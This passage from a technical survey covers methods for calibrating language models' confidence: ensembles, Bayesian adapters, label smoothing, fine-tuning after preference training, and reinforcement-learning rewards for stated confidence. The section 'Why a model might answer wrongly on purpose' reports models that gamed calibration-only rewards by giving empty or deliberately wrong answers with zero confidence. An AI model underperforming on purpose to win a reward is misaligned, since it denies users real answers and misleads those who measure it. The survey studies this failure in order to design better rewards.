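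### Whether ensemble members are too alike

Ensembles had worked well on networks trained from scratch but had a weaker effect on pretrained models. Xiao and colleagues suggest this may be because all five members of an ensemble start from the same pretrained checkpoint (the saved weights of one pretraining run) and so tend to make the same mistakes. Xiao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and Plex seems to be evidence against it, since a form of ensembling is one of Plex's main components.

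T5-Plex has the same problem, however. To save compute, Tran and colleagues started from the official T5 checkpoints and added BatchEnsemble only in fine-tuning. The ensemble members therefore share their pretraining and nearly all their weights, and only the small vectors start out different. So if BatchEnsemble did better than an ordinary ensemble, it was not because its members were pretrained more independently.

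An ordinary ensemble of the 250-million-parameter T5 did as poorly as one would expect from the 2022 explanation. Its selective-prediction score on the ordinary inference test was 0.961, the same as a single model's. BatchEnsemble alone and Monte Carlo dropout both scored 0.973. Both methods disturb the network's internal layers, which may matter more here than having separate members. An ordinary ensemble with Gaussian process layers scored highest, at 0.975, but according to Tran and colleagues it needed ten times the memory and computing.

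The image models allow a direct test, because Tran and colleagues could pretrain several from scratch. They averaged various uncertainty measures into a score out of 100:

| Model | Single | Four fine-tuned from one checkpoint | Four pretrained separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 92.71 | 92.83 | 93.44 |
| Mixture of experts | 91.97 | 92.82 | 93.51 |

An ensemble of ordinary Vision Transformers gained 0.12 points when its members shared a checkpoint, compared with 0.73 when they did not. With a mixture of experts, which sends each part of the image through a few of its many subnetworks, the ensemble kept more than half of its gain. A shared checkpoint can therefore explain weak ensembles, but the size of its effect depends on the model.

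*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* extends the test to text prediction. It trains small models that share part of their training, then continue separately with the data in different orders. The later the models separate, the less they disagree, and their disagreement declines as a power law. The study concludes that ensembles of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapters, which separate only after pretraining, are significantly less diverse than ensembles of models with separate training histories.

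Disagreement also shrinks with size, by 24% to 37% for a tenfold increase in parameters. But the avoidable loss that remains after averaging shrinks faster, so ensembles recover a larger share of the total avoidable loss in larger models.

The same analysis implies that averaging the members' probabilities doesn't always improve calibration, because it lowers the log loss and raises the entropy. Suppose each member is calibrated, with both quantities at 2.00 nats per token. If averaging lowers the loss to 1.95 and raises the entropy to 2.05, the ensemble predicts better than its members but is underconfident. Ensembling improves calibration when the members are overconfident, as they often are after fine-tuning. For base models that are already calibrated, the benefit is a lower loss.

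Developers can make adapters less alike. *ST-LoRA* (2026), which labels regions in farming images, finds that LoRA ensembles are less diverse than ensembles of fully trained networks, but that randomly altering the training images closes most of the gap. *POETS* (2026) trains several adapters on one shared language model. Their outputs differ more when each adapter is trained on a different random resample of the data, and when the adapters have a higher rank and so more trainable weights.

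### Bayesian adapters

Variational inference came last in 2022, but later methods based on it do much better. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to each chosen weight matrix. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both B and A random and uses smaller matrices to control their distribution. Training minimizes the log loss plus a KL penalty, as in the last-layer method, but several layers are now random. Each draw gives a slightly different model, and the final prediction averages the predictions of four such models.

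They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on six sets of commonsense questions with fixed answer options. They also trained it on one of the sets and tested it on four unfamiliar subjects: computer science, engineering, law and health. The table averages the ECE values they report, in percentage points.

| Method | Six familiar sets | Four new subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 18.0 | 35.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 17.3 | 35.0 |
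| Checkpoint ensemble | 15.2 | 30.7 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 15.2 | 24.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.4 | 18.2 |
| BLoB | 5.1 | 19.2 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.8 | 17.2 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.0 | 15.2 |

The last-layer version from 2022 was based on Bayes by Backprop, an older variational method. BLoB also learns a center and a width for adapter weights during training. The Laplace approximation starts from a finished adapter and fits a bell curve around its weights, which is wide where changing them hardly affects the loss.

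Temperature scaling again beats dropout and ensembling by a wide margin. The checkpoint ensemble averages three versions saved during a single training run, so its members are even more alike than the five networks from 2022. Bayes by Backprop again does poorly, and on the smallest dataset it also lowers accuracy from 68.0% to 56.5%.

The three newer Bayesian methods improve on temperature scaling by less than two points on familiar questions. The 84% reduction in ECE that Lin and colleagues emphasize is for one dataset. Average ECE across all six fell by 72%, slightly less than with the Laplace approximation. Their method has the clearest advantage on new subjects, although an error of 15 points is still large. Averaging four draws takes 2.8 times as long as running plain LoRA, while temperature scaling adds almost no time.

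Other work reduces the number of random quantities. Samplawski, Cobb and Acharya (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, limit the number of random dimensions to the adapter's rank. This adds only about 1,000 parameters, and it let them use a base model four times as large as those in earlier Bayesian work. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) learns which of an adapter's components should be active and does better than switching components off at random.

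*BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) lets the amount of noise depend on the input. When it was used to predict an electronic property of porous crystals, its uncertainty estimates correlated more strongly with the actual errors than a LoRA ensemble's did, although correlation does not measure calibration.

### Label smoothing in supervised fine-tuning

For a text generator, the "labels" are all the tokens in the vocabulary. Huang and colleagues applied label smoothing to every token during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with β = 0.1. After training on the Tulu 3 collection of instructions, three models had these results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects:

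| Model | ECE without smoothing | ECE with smoothing | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.096 | 0.028 | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.050 | 0.012 | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.341 | 0.020 | 53.3% | 53.1% |

The gains were smaller with another instruction set, Alpaca, where Llama3-8B's ECE fell from 0.113 to 0.073. Smoothing also helped little in the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Huang and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary size. For one token to have a probability of 0.9 when all the others are equally likely, its logit has to exceed theirs by 12.6 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and by 14.0 with 128,000. The logits come from the model's internal vector, and a small model's shorter vector limits how far apart they can be. A small model with a large vocabulary therefore has trouble becoming overconfident, so smoothing,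 which can only correct overconfidence, has little effect.

Gemma2-2B is an exception because it gained the most despite being small and having an even larger vocabulary. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to a cap on its logits, which they say makes overconfidence easier. This is puzzling, because a cap would seem to limit confidence.

Wang and colleagues smooth selectively. They had found that a model becomes overconfident mainly on facts it already knows, so their method, CogCalib, adds a smoothing penalty only for those. During training, it treats an example as known if its log loss is below a threshold t:

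loss = log loss + α × penalty, if log loss ≤ t;
loss = log loss, otherwise.

Because the model keeps learning, CogCalib regularly resets t to the value that best separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Like focal loss, CogCalib limits confidence on easy examples, but it leaves the loss on hard ones unchanged.

For Llama3-8B, ECE was 57% lower on average than with standard fine-tuning. On multiple-choice tasks alone, it was 56% lower than with temperature scaling and 65% lower than with standard fine-tuning, which suggests a smaller gain on open-ended questions. The threshold is also less reliable on open-ended tasks, where it identified known and unknown examples correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 99% on multiple-choice tasks. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) adapts fine-tuning to a different cause of miscalibration, preference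 training.

### From labels to generated text

A generator that answers with a single letter is doing much the same task as the 2022 classifiers, so improvements on multiple-choice tests carry over most easily. Longer answers are less like classification, and confidence in them can be measured in other ways. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that two such measures for GPT-3's free-form answers, average token probability and agreement among samples, were both better calibrated than a fine-tuned BERT model. ELECTRA, the model recommended in 2022, was trained to detect replaced words rather than to generate text, so that recommendation does not help in choosing a generator.

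Temperature scaling doesn't change the label a classifier chooses, but it does affect the text a generator samples, including its wording and how likely an odd token is to appear. A developer could avoid this by applying the fitted temperature only when computing confidence. But a temperature fitted to single tokens may not calibrate the probabilities of whole answers, which also depend on how many ways each answer can be phrased.

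Label smoothing could do more harm. A network that fully minimized the smoothed loss with β = 0.1 would write as people do 90% of the time and pick a token at random from the vocabulary the other 10%. A 20-token reply would have a 12% chance of containing no random picks. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and human text at 1 nat per token, the log loss would be at most 1.11 nats per token, but the entropy would be about 2.4. The model could therefore be well calibrated on an exam but far from entropy calibrated. Truncation methods such as nucleus sampling would remove most of the random tokens, and a real network may not fit the targets this closely. The exams that Huang and colleagues used would not show whether the problem occurred.

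Focal loss raises a similar concern. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the expected loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.56. Applying focal loss to every token would therefore make a model underconfident if its token probabilities were already calibrated.

Lin and colleagues tested Bayesian adapters on text. The adapters lowered the ECE of next-token predictions on Wikipedia articles from 1.48% to 1.41%, a small gain because there was little error to remove. The gain was larger for chains of thought on competition mathematics, where the ECE of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell from 12.2% to 5.8%, compared with 10.7% for temperature scaling. For the final answers, Lin and colleagues report only accuracy, which rose from 49.8% to 51.1%, so the result doesn't establish that the model's confidence in those answers is well calibrated.

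*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) measures how much an ensemble's whole answers differ in meaning. It trains five LoRA adapters with different random seeds, generates each adapter's most likely reply, and computes the entropy over the meanings of the five replies. The entropy ranges from zero, when all five replies have the same meaning, to log 5 (about 1.61), when all five differ. The adapters share a base model, so they may also share its mistakes. An entropy of zero can therefore mean either that the model has learned the answer or that the adapters are too similar to give different ones.

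## Restoring calibration after training on human preferences

Preference training can make a model overconfident, as repeated fine-tuning can, but for a different reason. The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU before and after post-training (the stages after pretraining), and compared the probability it gave each answer letter with how often that letter was right. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but the post-trained model was significantly less so. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, so lost knowledge doesn't explain the change.

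The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training. But among the three related Mistral models that Nakkiran and colleagues compared, only the one trained with DPO was badly miscalibrated.

### Preference collapse

The reward model in RLHF learns a score r for each response, such that the share of people who prefer response 1 to response 2 is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

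The language model then learns to maximize

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model,

where the reference model is the version from before preference training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. In the ideal solution, which is the same for DPO, the model's odds of giving response 1 rather than response 2 are

reference model's odds × (odds that a person prefers response 1)^(1/β).

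Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, point out that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds that people prefer one response over another to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of people prefer response 1, the odds are 4 to 1. With β = 0.1 and a neutral reference model, the trained model's odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so it gives response 1 99.9999% of the time. If only 51% of people prefer response 1, the model gives it 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.01.

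Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, but removing it would make the problem worse, because the model would then always give the response with the highest reward. The difficulty is that the penalty's weight, β, determines both how closely the model follows the reference model and how much it exaggerates people's preferences.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model practically ignores the minority's preference. They emphasize a different cause, the reference model's bias. Suppose the reference model is 9 times as likely to give response 1 as response 2, while 60% of people prefer response 2. Even with β = 1, the trained model's odds of giving response 1 are 9 × 4/6 = 6, so it gives the less popular response 86% of the time. In the pairs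 of responses they sampled, the reference model usually assigned one a far higher probability than the other, perhaps because longer responses have much lower probabilities than shorter ones.

None of this directly concerns whether answers are correct, but in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Jiancong Xiao, Bojian Hou and colleagues argue that training a model to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses also makes it put too much on one of the four options in a multiple-choice exam, whether or not that option is correct. (Jiancong Xiao also led the 2024 study, but the 2022 comparison of pretrained models was by a different Xiao.)

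Their evidence for this is indirect. They observed overconfidence on exams after preference training, but did not vary the amount of collapse to see whether calibration changed with it. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) comes closer to testing this. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model, expected calibration error (ECE) rose during preference training, and a stronger penalty limited the rise. It also proves that ECE can rise by at most 2√(2D) on average, where D is the KL divergence between the two models. This limit is uninformative once D reaches 0.125, because it is then 1 and ECE cannot exceed 1.

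Real models also remain far from the near-certainty that the formula predicts. One Llama model that Xiao, Hou and colleagues tested after DPO answered 62% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.195. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 82%.

### Fine-tuning on exam questions

Xiao, Hou and colleagues restore a model's calibration after preference training, because developers often have access only to the final version. Their basic method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the model on multiple-choice questions by minimizing the log loss on the letter of the correct answer. CFT needs no explicit calibration term in its loss, and adding one made little difference.

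They suggest that the model learns facts about the subject and so becomes less confident in wrong answers. Elsewhere, they write that CFT teaches patterns rather than knowledge, which fits the small change in accuracy better. A simpler explanation is that an overconfident model can reduce its log loss by becoming less confident, at least until it memorizes the training questions.

The second method, regularized CFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, which raises accuracy much more but leaves the model overconfident. To counter this, each pass through the data alternates between two steps:

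1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's confidence in its top answer, and measure the accuracy in each bin.
2. Train on the log loss plus λ times a penalty, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and a set of target probabilities. The target for the top answer is the accuracy of its bin, and the other options share the rest.

Suppose the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.95 on each question in a group and is right on 75% of them. The penalty pulls that probability toward 0.75 on every question in the group. When the top answer is wrong, this works against the log loss, which pulls probability toward the correct answer.

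They chose four poorly calibrated models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to test. They left out the official Llama-3.1-8B because its calibration was already decent, so the results do not show how common poor calibration is. They describe Vicuna-7B as an RLHF model, but their appendix mentions only fine-tuning on conversations that users had shared. The other three models were trained with DPO.

Each model made five passes over 3,000 questions from MMLU, a medical exam and a set of elementary science questions. The test sets were 2,000 other questions from the same sources and 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a collection of school science questions. The second set counts as a new domain, but it is not very different from the training data. The table gives the ECE of the top answer:

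| Model | Test questions | Original | Temperature scaling | CFT | Regularized CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | Familiar | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Vicuna-7B | Familiar | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| Olmo2-7B | Familiar | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
| Mistral-7B | Familiar | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | New | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.081 |
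| Vicuna-7B | New | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| Olmo2-7B | New | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 | 0.078 |
| Mistral-7B | New | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 | 0.073 |

CFT had the lowest calibration error on familiar questions for all four models. On new questions, it clearly beat temperature scaling for two models, tied with it for one, and did worse for Vicuna. It did better than label smoothing in every comparison. Regularized CFT was less well calibrated than temperature scaling on familiar questions for Olmo and Mistral.

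CFT does less well on a second measure, class-wise ECE, which checks each answer letter separately, for example whether C is right 30% of the time when the model gives it a probability of 0.3. On familiar questions, temperature scaling had a lower class-wise error than CFT for all four models (0.036 versus 0.080 for Olmo). On new questions, CFT did better for three of the four.

The fine-tuned models kept most of the benefits of preference training. When GPT-4 compared their chat responses with the original models', it preferred the CFT responses for two models and the original responses for the other two. Xiao, Hou and colleagues did not test whether the confidence of these longer responses had improved.

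Temperature scaling normally requires questions with known answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a pretrained model as the guide instead. With the open model Gemma-3-12B as the guide, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. For a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with SFT and DPO, ECE on medical questions fell from 25.2% to 5.4%.

### What the accuracy gains cost

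Regularized CFT raised the Llama model's accuracy on familiar questions from 62.3% to 83.4%, while CFT raised it to 64.1%. On new questions, both methods raised accuracy from 78.1% to about 80%. Most of the extra learning was therefore specific to the three sources of training questions.

The penalty contributed little to this combination of accuracy and calibration. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the Llama model had 89.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.088. With λ = 1, its accuracy was 83.4% and its ECE was 0.090. Olmo and Mistral also lost accuracy, with almost no change in ECE. Only Vicuna's ECE fell substantially, from 0.122 to 0.047, but its accuracy dropped from 83.2% to 60.2%. A weaker penalty (λ = 0.4) made both accuracy and ECE worse for all four models.

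One likely reason is that the procedure measures each bin's accuracy on the training questions. Once the model has learned those questions, its answers in the most confident bin are almost always right, so the target is close to 1 and the penalty doesn't restrain confidence on new questions. The Llama model trained without the penalty had an ECE slightly below its error rate of 10.4%, like the memorizing networks in earlier sections.

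### Calibratable and non-calibratable models

Xiao, Hou and colleagues explain the trade-off with a theory based on a threshold, a*, which is the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. Models below the threshold are "calibratable", meaning that they could become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while models above it are "non-calibratable". They place most preference-trained models below the threshold and the models from regularized CFT above it.

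But a model that gives every correct answer a probability of 1 has perfect accuracy and an ECE of zero. If such a model is allowed, a* is 1 and nothing lies above the boundary. Two of the paper's theorems assume that a model can represent any probability distribution, which would include this model's.

This objection doesn't require perfect accuracy. Suppose the Llama model from regularized CFT kept all its answers, but always gave its chosen letter a probability of 0.834 and each of the others 0.055. Its accuracy would still be 83.4%, and the ECE of its chosen answers would be zero. Such constant confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the definition of a* depends only on accuracy and ECE.

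The boundary therefore depends on what a particular kind of network can learn from a particular kind of training. Once the set of possible models is limited in this way, any model more accurate than a* is miscalibrated by definition. The theorems don't establish how miscalibrated it is, because they give a lower limit on a model's distance from the ideal model, and ECE can be smaller than that distance.

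Xiao, Hou and colleagues leave open where the boundary lies for a given architecture and which training methods put a model on either side of it. One fine-tuning recipe in their experiments produced an ECE of 0.090 at an accuracy of 83.4%, but the experiments do not rule out a better result. For example, temperature scaling after regularized CFT would keep the accuracy and might well reduce the calibration error.

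### Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, also use log loss to recalibrate a finished model, but they include open-ended questions. For those, the model writes an answer and is then asked "Is this answer correct?" Its confidence is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". On classification tasks, its confidence is the probability of the chosen label divided by the combined probability of all permitted labels.

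Qwen3-4B-Instruct's last training stage was reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning it on 5,000 examples from each of seven tasks lowered average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and accuracy from 78.2% to 82.0%. The test questions came from the same tasks as the training data, so these figures don't show whether the improvement in calibration extends to new tasks.

For mathematics and trivia, Xie and colleagues trained the model on correct answers it had written itself. Training on the original solutions to the mathematics problems lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%. For the classification tasks, they used the original labels. They also included examples of right and wrong answers with the correct verdict, to teach the model to judge answers.

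They trained two other copies on the same data, one with DPO and one with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. The differences are easiest to see in the middle of the range. For each version, Xie and colleagues sorted the trivia answers into ten equal groups by confidence. The table shows the fifth and sixth groups:

| Training | Accuracy, fifth group | Confidence | Accuracy, sixth group | Confidence |
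|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45% | 1.00 | 59% | 1.00 |
| SFT | 44% | 0.46 | 64% | 0.64 |
| GRPO | 44% | 0.01 | 67% | 0.96 |
| DPO | 42% | 0.29 | 62% | 1.00 |

After GRPO, confidence jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as accuracy passes 50%. Xie and colleagues note this change without explaining it, but it follows from the reward, which was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The best policy under this reward, as under any reward for correctness, is to choose the likelier option with certainty, so the model should always say "Yes" when the answer is more likely right than wrong. SFT instead minimizes log loss on the same verdicts, and expected log loss is lowest when the model's confidence equals the true probability.

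GRPO and DPO nevertheless lowered average ECE, to 0.135 and 0.117. Xie and colleagues attribute this to higher accuracy, which brought accuracy closer to the model's near-certain confidence. The experiment shows that SFT can restore the model's calibration, but not that reinforcement learning caused the original miscalibration, because it did not include the model from before reinforcement learning.

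The repair helps a system decide whether to look something up. Xie and colleagues let the model retrieve documents only when its confidence was below a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions for which the original model retrieved documents rose only from 25% to 31%. After SFT, it rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the model trained with SFT retrieved documents for 58% of the questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from always retrieving.

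### Changing the preference objective

Other researchers try to prevent the damage during preference training. Xiao, Li and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, chosen so that the ideal model gives each response as often as the reward model's preferences imply. This change alone ruined the text of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Because there are so many meaningless texts and a reward model is not trained to score them, they kept the old penalty for responses that are very unlikely under the reference model. For Llama-2-7B, this version reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57.

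Slocum and colleagues keep both influences but give each its own setting. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximizes

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy with the reference model.

Cross-entropy is the average negative log probability that the reference model gives to the trained model's responses. If α = β, the objective is the standard one. The ideal solution raises people's odds to the power 1/α and the reference model's odds to the power β/α. With α = 1 and a neutral reference model, an 80% preference stays at 80%.

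In the ideal case, raising α has the same effect as applying a higher temperature to whole responses from a DPO model, as in the whole-text adjustments described earlier. It therefore adds variety without making odd tokens much more common. In the experiments, a Mistral model was less calibrated on MMLU and TruthfulQA after DPO than after SFT. Moderately higher values of α made it better calibrated than the SFT version, with accuracy similar to DPO's.

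Full matching at α = 1 was not the best choice in practice. Slocum and colleagues suggest that some disagreement between raters is noise, so it can help to exaggerate the majority view a little. Matching preferences also reproduces raters' mistakes. If 80% of raters prefer a false answer, a model that matches them perfectly will give that answer 80% of the time.

### Rewards that favor confident statements

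Preference training can also distort the confidence a model states in words. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached a high or a low confidence score to the same response and passed both versions to reward models. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence version, even when people had rejected the response.

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies, neither of which requires correct answers. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on responses that people chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

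new reward = r + 2 × (r − average reward) × (s − 0.5),

where r is the reward for the response without its confidence statement, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A response that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points if the model states a confidence of 0.9, and a response one point below average loses 0.8.

For a Llama3-8B model answering commonsense questions directly, the second method gave an ECE of 0.046, compared with 0.173 after ordinary RLHF and 0.208 before it. Accuracy was 77%, about the same as with ordinary RLHF. But the AUROC was only 0.58, so the stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On mathematics problems answered without reasoning, where the model was right about 10% of the time, ECE was still 0.80.

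The adjusted reward isn't a proper scoring rule. It is linear in the stated confidence s, so the expected reward is highest at a confidence of 1 when the response's expected score is above average, and at 0 when it is below average. It also uses the reward model's score in place of correctness, which fails when people prefer a well-written wrong answer.

Leng and colleagues also added the comparisons from their first method to DPO, which lowered ECE without reducing accuracy. *TUR-DPO* (2026) instead gives less weight to preference pairs whose labels are uncertain. It reports lower ECE and Brier scores than DPO, with the largest gains at high confidence. However, it computes both metrics partly from a separate verifier's probabilities, so they are weaker evidence about the language model's own probabilities.

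For long answers, *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) builds preference pairs by correcting the stated confidence of individual claims, lowering it for false claims and raising it for true ones. The answers in each pair differ only in stated confidence, so the model can't satisfy the preference by writing about something easier. The paper argues that adding a proper scoring rule to the reward in reinforcement learning gives a weak signal for long answers, because the sampled answers differ more in what they claim than in how well calibrated they are.

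## Rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately

Fine-tuning with log loss can correct the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, but most users see only what the model writes. Researchers have therefore trained models to write an accurate probability next to each answer. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to do this on elementary mathematics problems. Its stated confidence was reasonably well calibrated, even when they changed the type of problem. They also found that GPT-3 was not simply putting its token probabilities into words.

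This kind of fine-tuning needs a target confidence for every training example, but no one can observe the true probability that an answer is right, so Lin, Hilton and Evans used GPT-3's measured accuracy instead. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a target confidence because a proper scoring rule computes the reward from the probability the model states and whether an automatic check finds its answer right or wrong.

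### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and ends with a probability q. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (q − z)².

Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) pays only the first term, z, so the stated probability makes no difference. Under RLCR, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

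p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The best report is therefore q = p, which earns an average reward of p². If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model earns 0.36 on average by stating 0.6, and 0.27 by stating 0.9. Because p² rises with p, the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance would earn at most 0.09 on average.

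Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B separately on two datasets. The first, HotpotQA, has questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, which the prompt mixes with irrelevant ones. In two thirds of the 20,000 training questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. The second dataset contained 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

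They compared RLCR with the base model and with RLVR. After RLVR training, they asked the model for its confidence. They also tested RLVR with a classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained with log loss to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on the type of task used in training, and the averages of both over five or six other datasets.

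| Training data | Method | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
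| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLVR and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's ECE equals its error rate because the model stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1 for almost every answer. The same high confidence made it look well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test where every method was right about 90% of the time. The RLCR model stated confidences across the whole range and lost little or no accuracy.

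RLCR has a smaller lead in discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. On HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the RLVR model's stated confidence. The average probability of the RLVR model's answer tokens was badly calibrated but ranked answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.72. On mathematics, the separate classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 and RLCR had 0.67.

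The reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its written analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses became less than half as long. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

They also tried improving the analyses before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the model on 500 examples written by DeepSeek-R1. After training on mathematics, this version had the lowest ECE on new tasks, 0.18, but its accuracy there fell to 43.8%. It often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the answer. Adding a sentence to the prompt to warn against this raised accuracy to 49.8% and ECE to 0.21.

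The stated confidence can also help choose among several answers. Damani and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and weighted the votes by stated confidence, which gave the right answer more often than a plain majority vote. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found no reliable gain from weighted votes, so the benefit may depend on first training the model to state its confidence accurately.

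### Why a model might answer wrongly on purpose

RLCR's first term, the reward for being right, is essential. If the reward were only the negative Brier score, −(q − z)², a model with a 60% chance of being right would receive −0.24 on average by reporting 0.6. It would receive 0, the highest possible reward, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with this reward, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which resulted in perfect calibration and 0% accuracy.

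Even with a reward for correctness, a model can sometimes score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, a right answer with stated confidence q scores 1 + log q and a wrong one scores log(1 − q). A model that has probability p of being right and reports it honestly then scores, on average, p minus the entropy of the outcome. For p = 0.6, this is 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, which is below the 0 it would get for the deliberately wrong answer. An honest attempt scores higher only when p is above about 0.65.

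Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic and Brier scores as rewards in a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. With the logarithmic score, it gave an invalid answer and zero confidence almost every time. With the Brier score, it made real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time. The logarithmic score did not cause this problem on HotpotQA, where the model's accuracy was 59.5% and its ECE was 0.07.

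*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score with no reward for correctness. To avoid reinforcing wrong answers for being easy to judge, it splits each training example into two steps. The model first writes an answer, which then becomes a fixed part of the input. It then writes a confidence from 0 to 10, and the reward adjusts only the tokens of that number. The method also keeps the probabilities used in the reward slightly away from 0 and 1, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

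After they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, its ECE on new questions from that dataset fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Agreement among repeated samples, which requires much more computation, had an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.82. The two preference-training methods by Leng and colleagues had ECEs of 0.33 and 0.36 in this comparison.

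Splitting the task protects accuracy, but the same training can't also improve the answers. Damani and colleagues tried a similar split on a model already trained with RLVR, applying the Brier score only to the analysis and confidence. Accuracy was 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. They suggest that after RLVR, the model's outputs varied too little for it to learn from them.

### Rewards that leave no incentive to cheat

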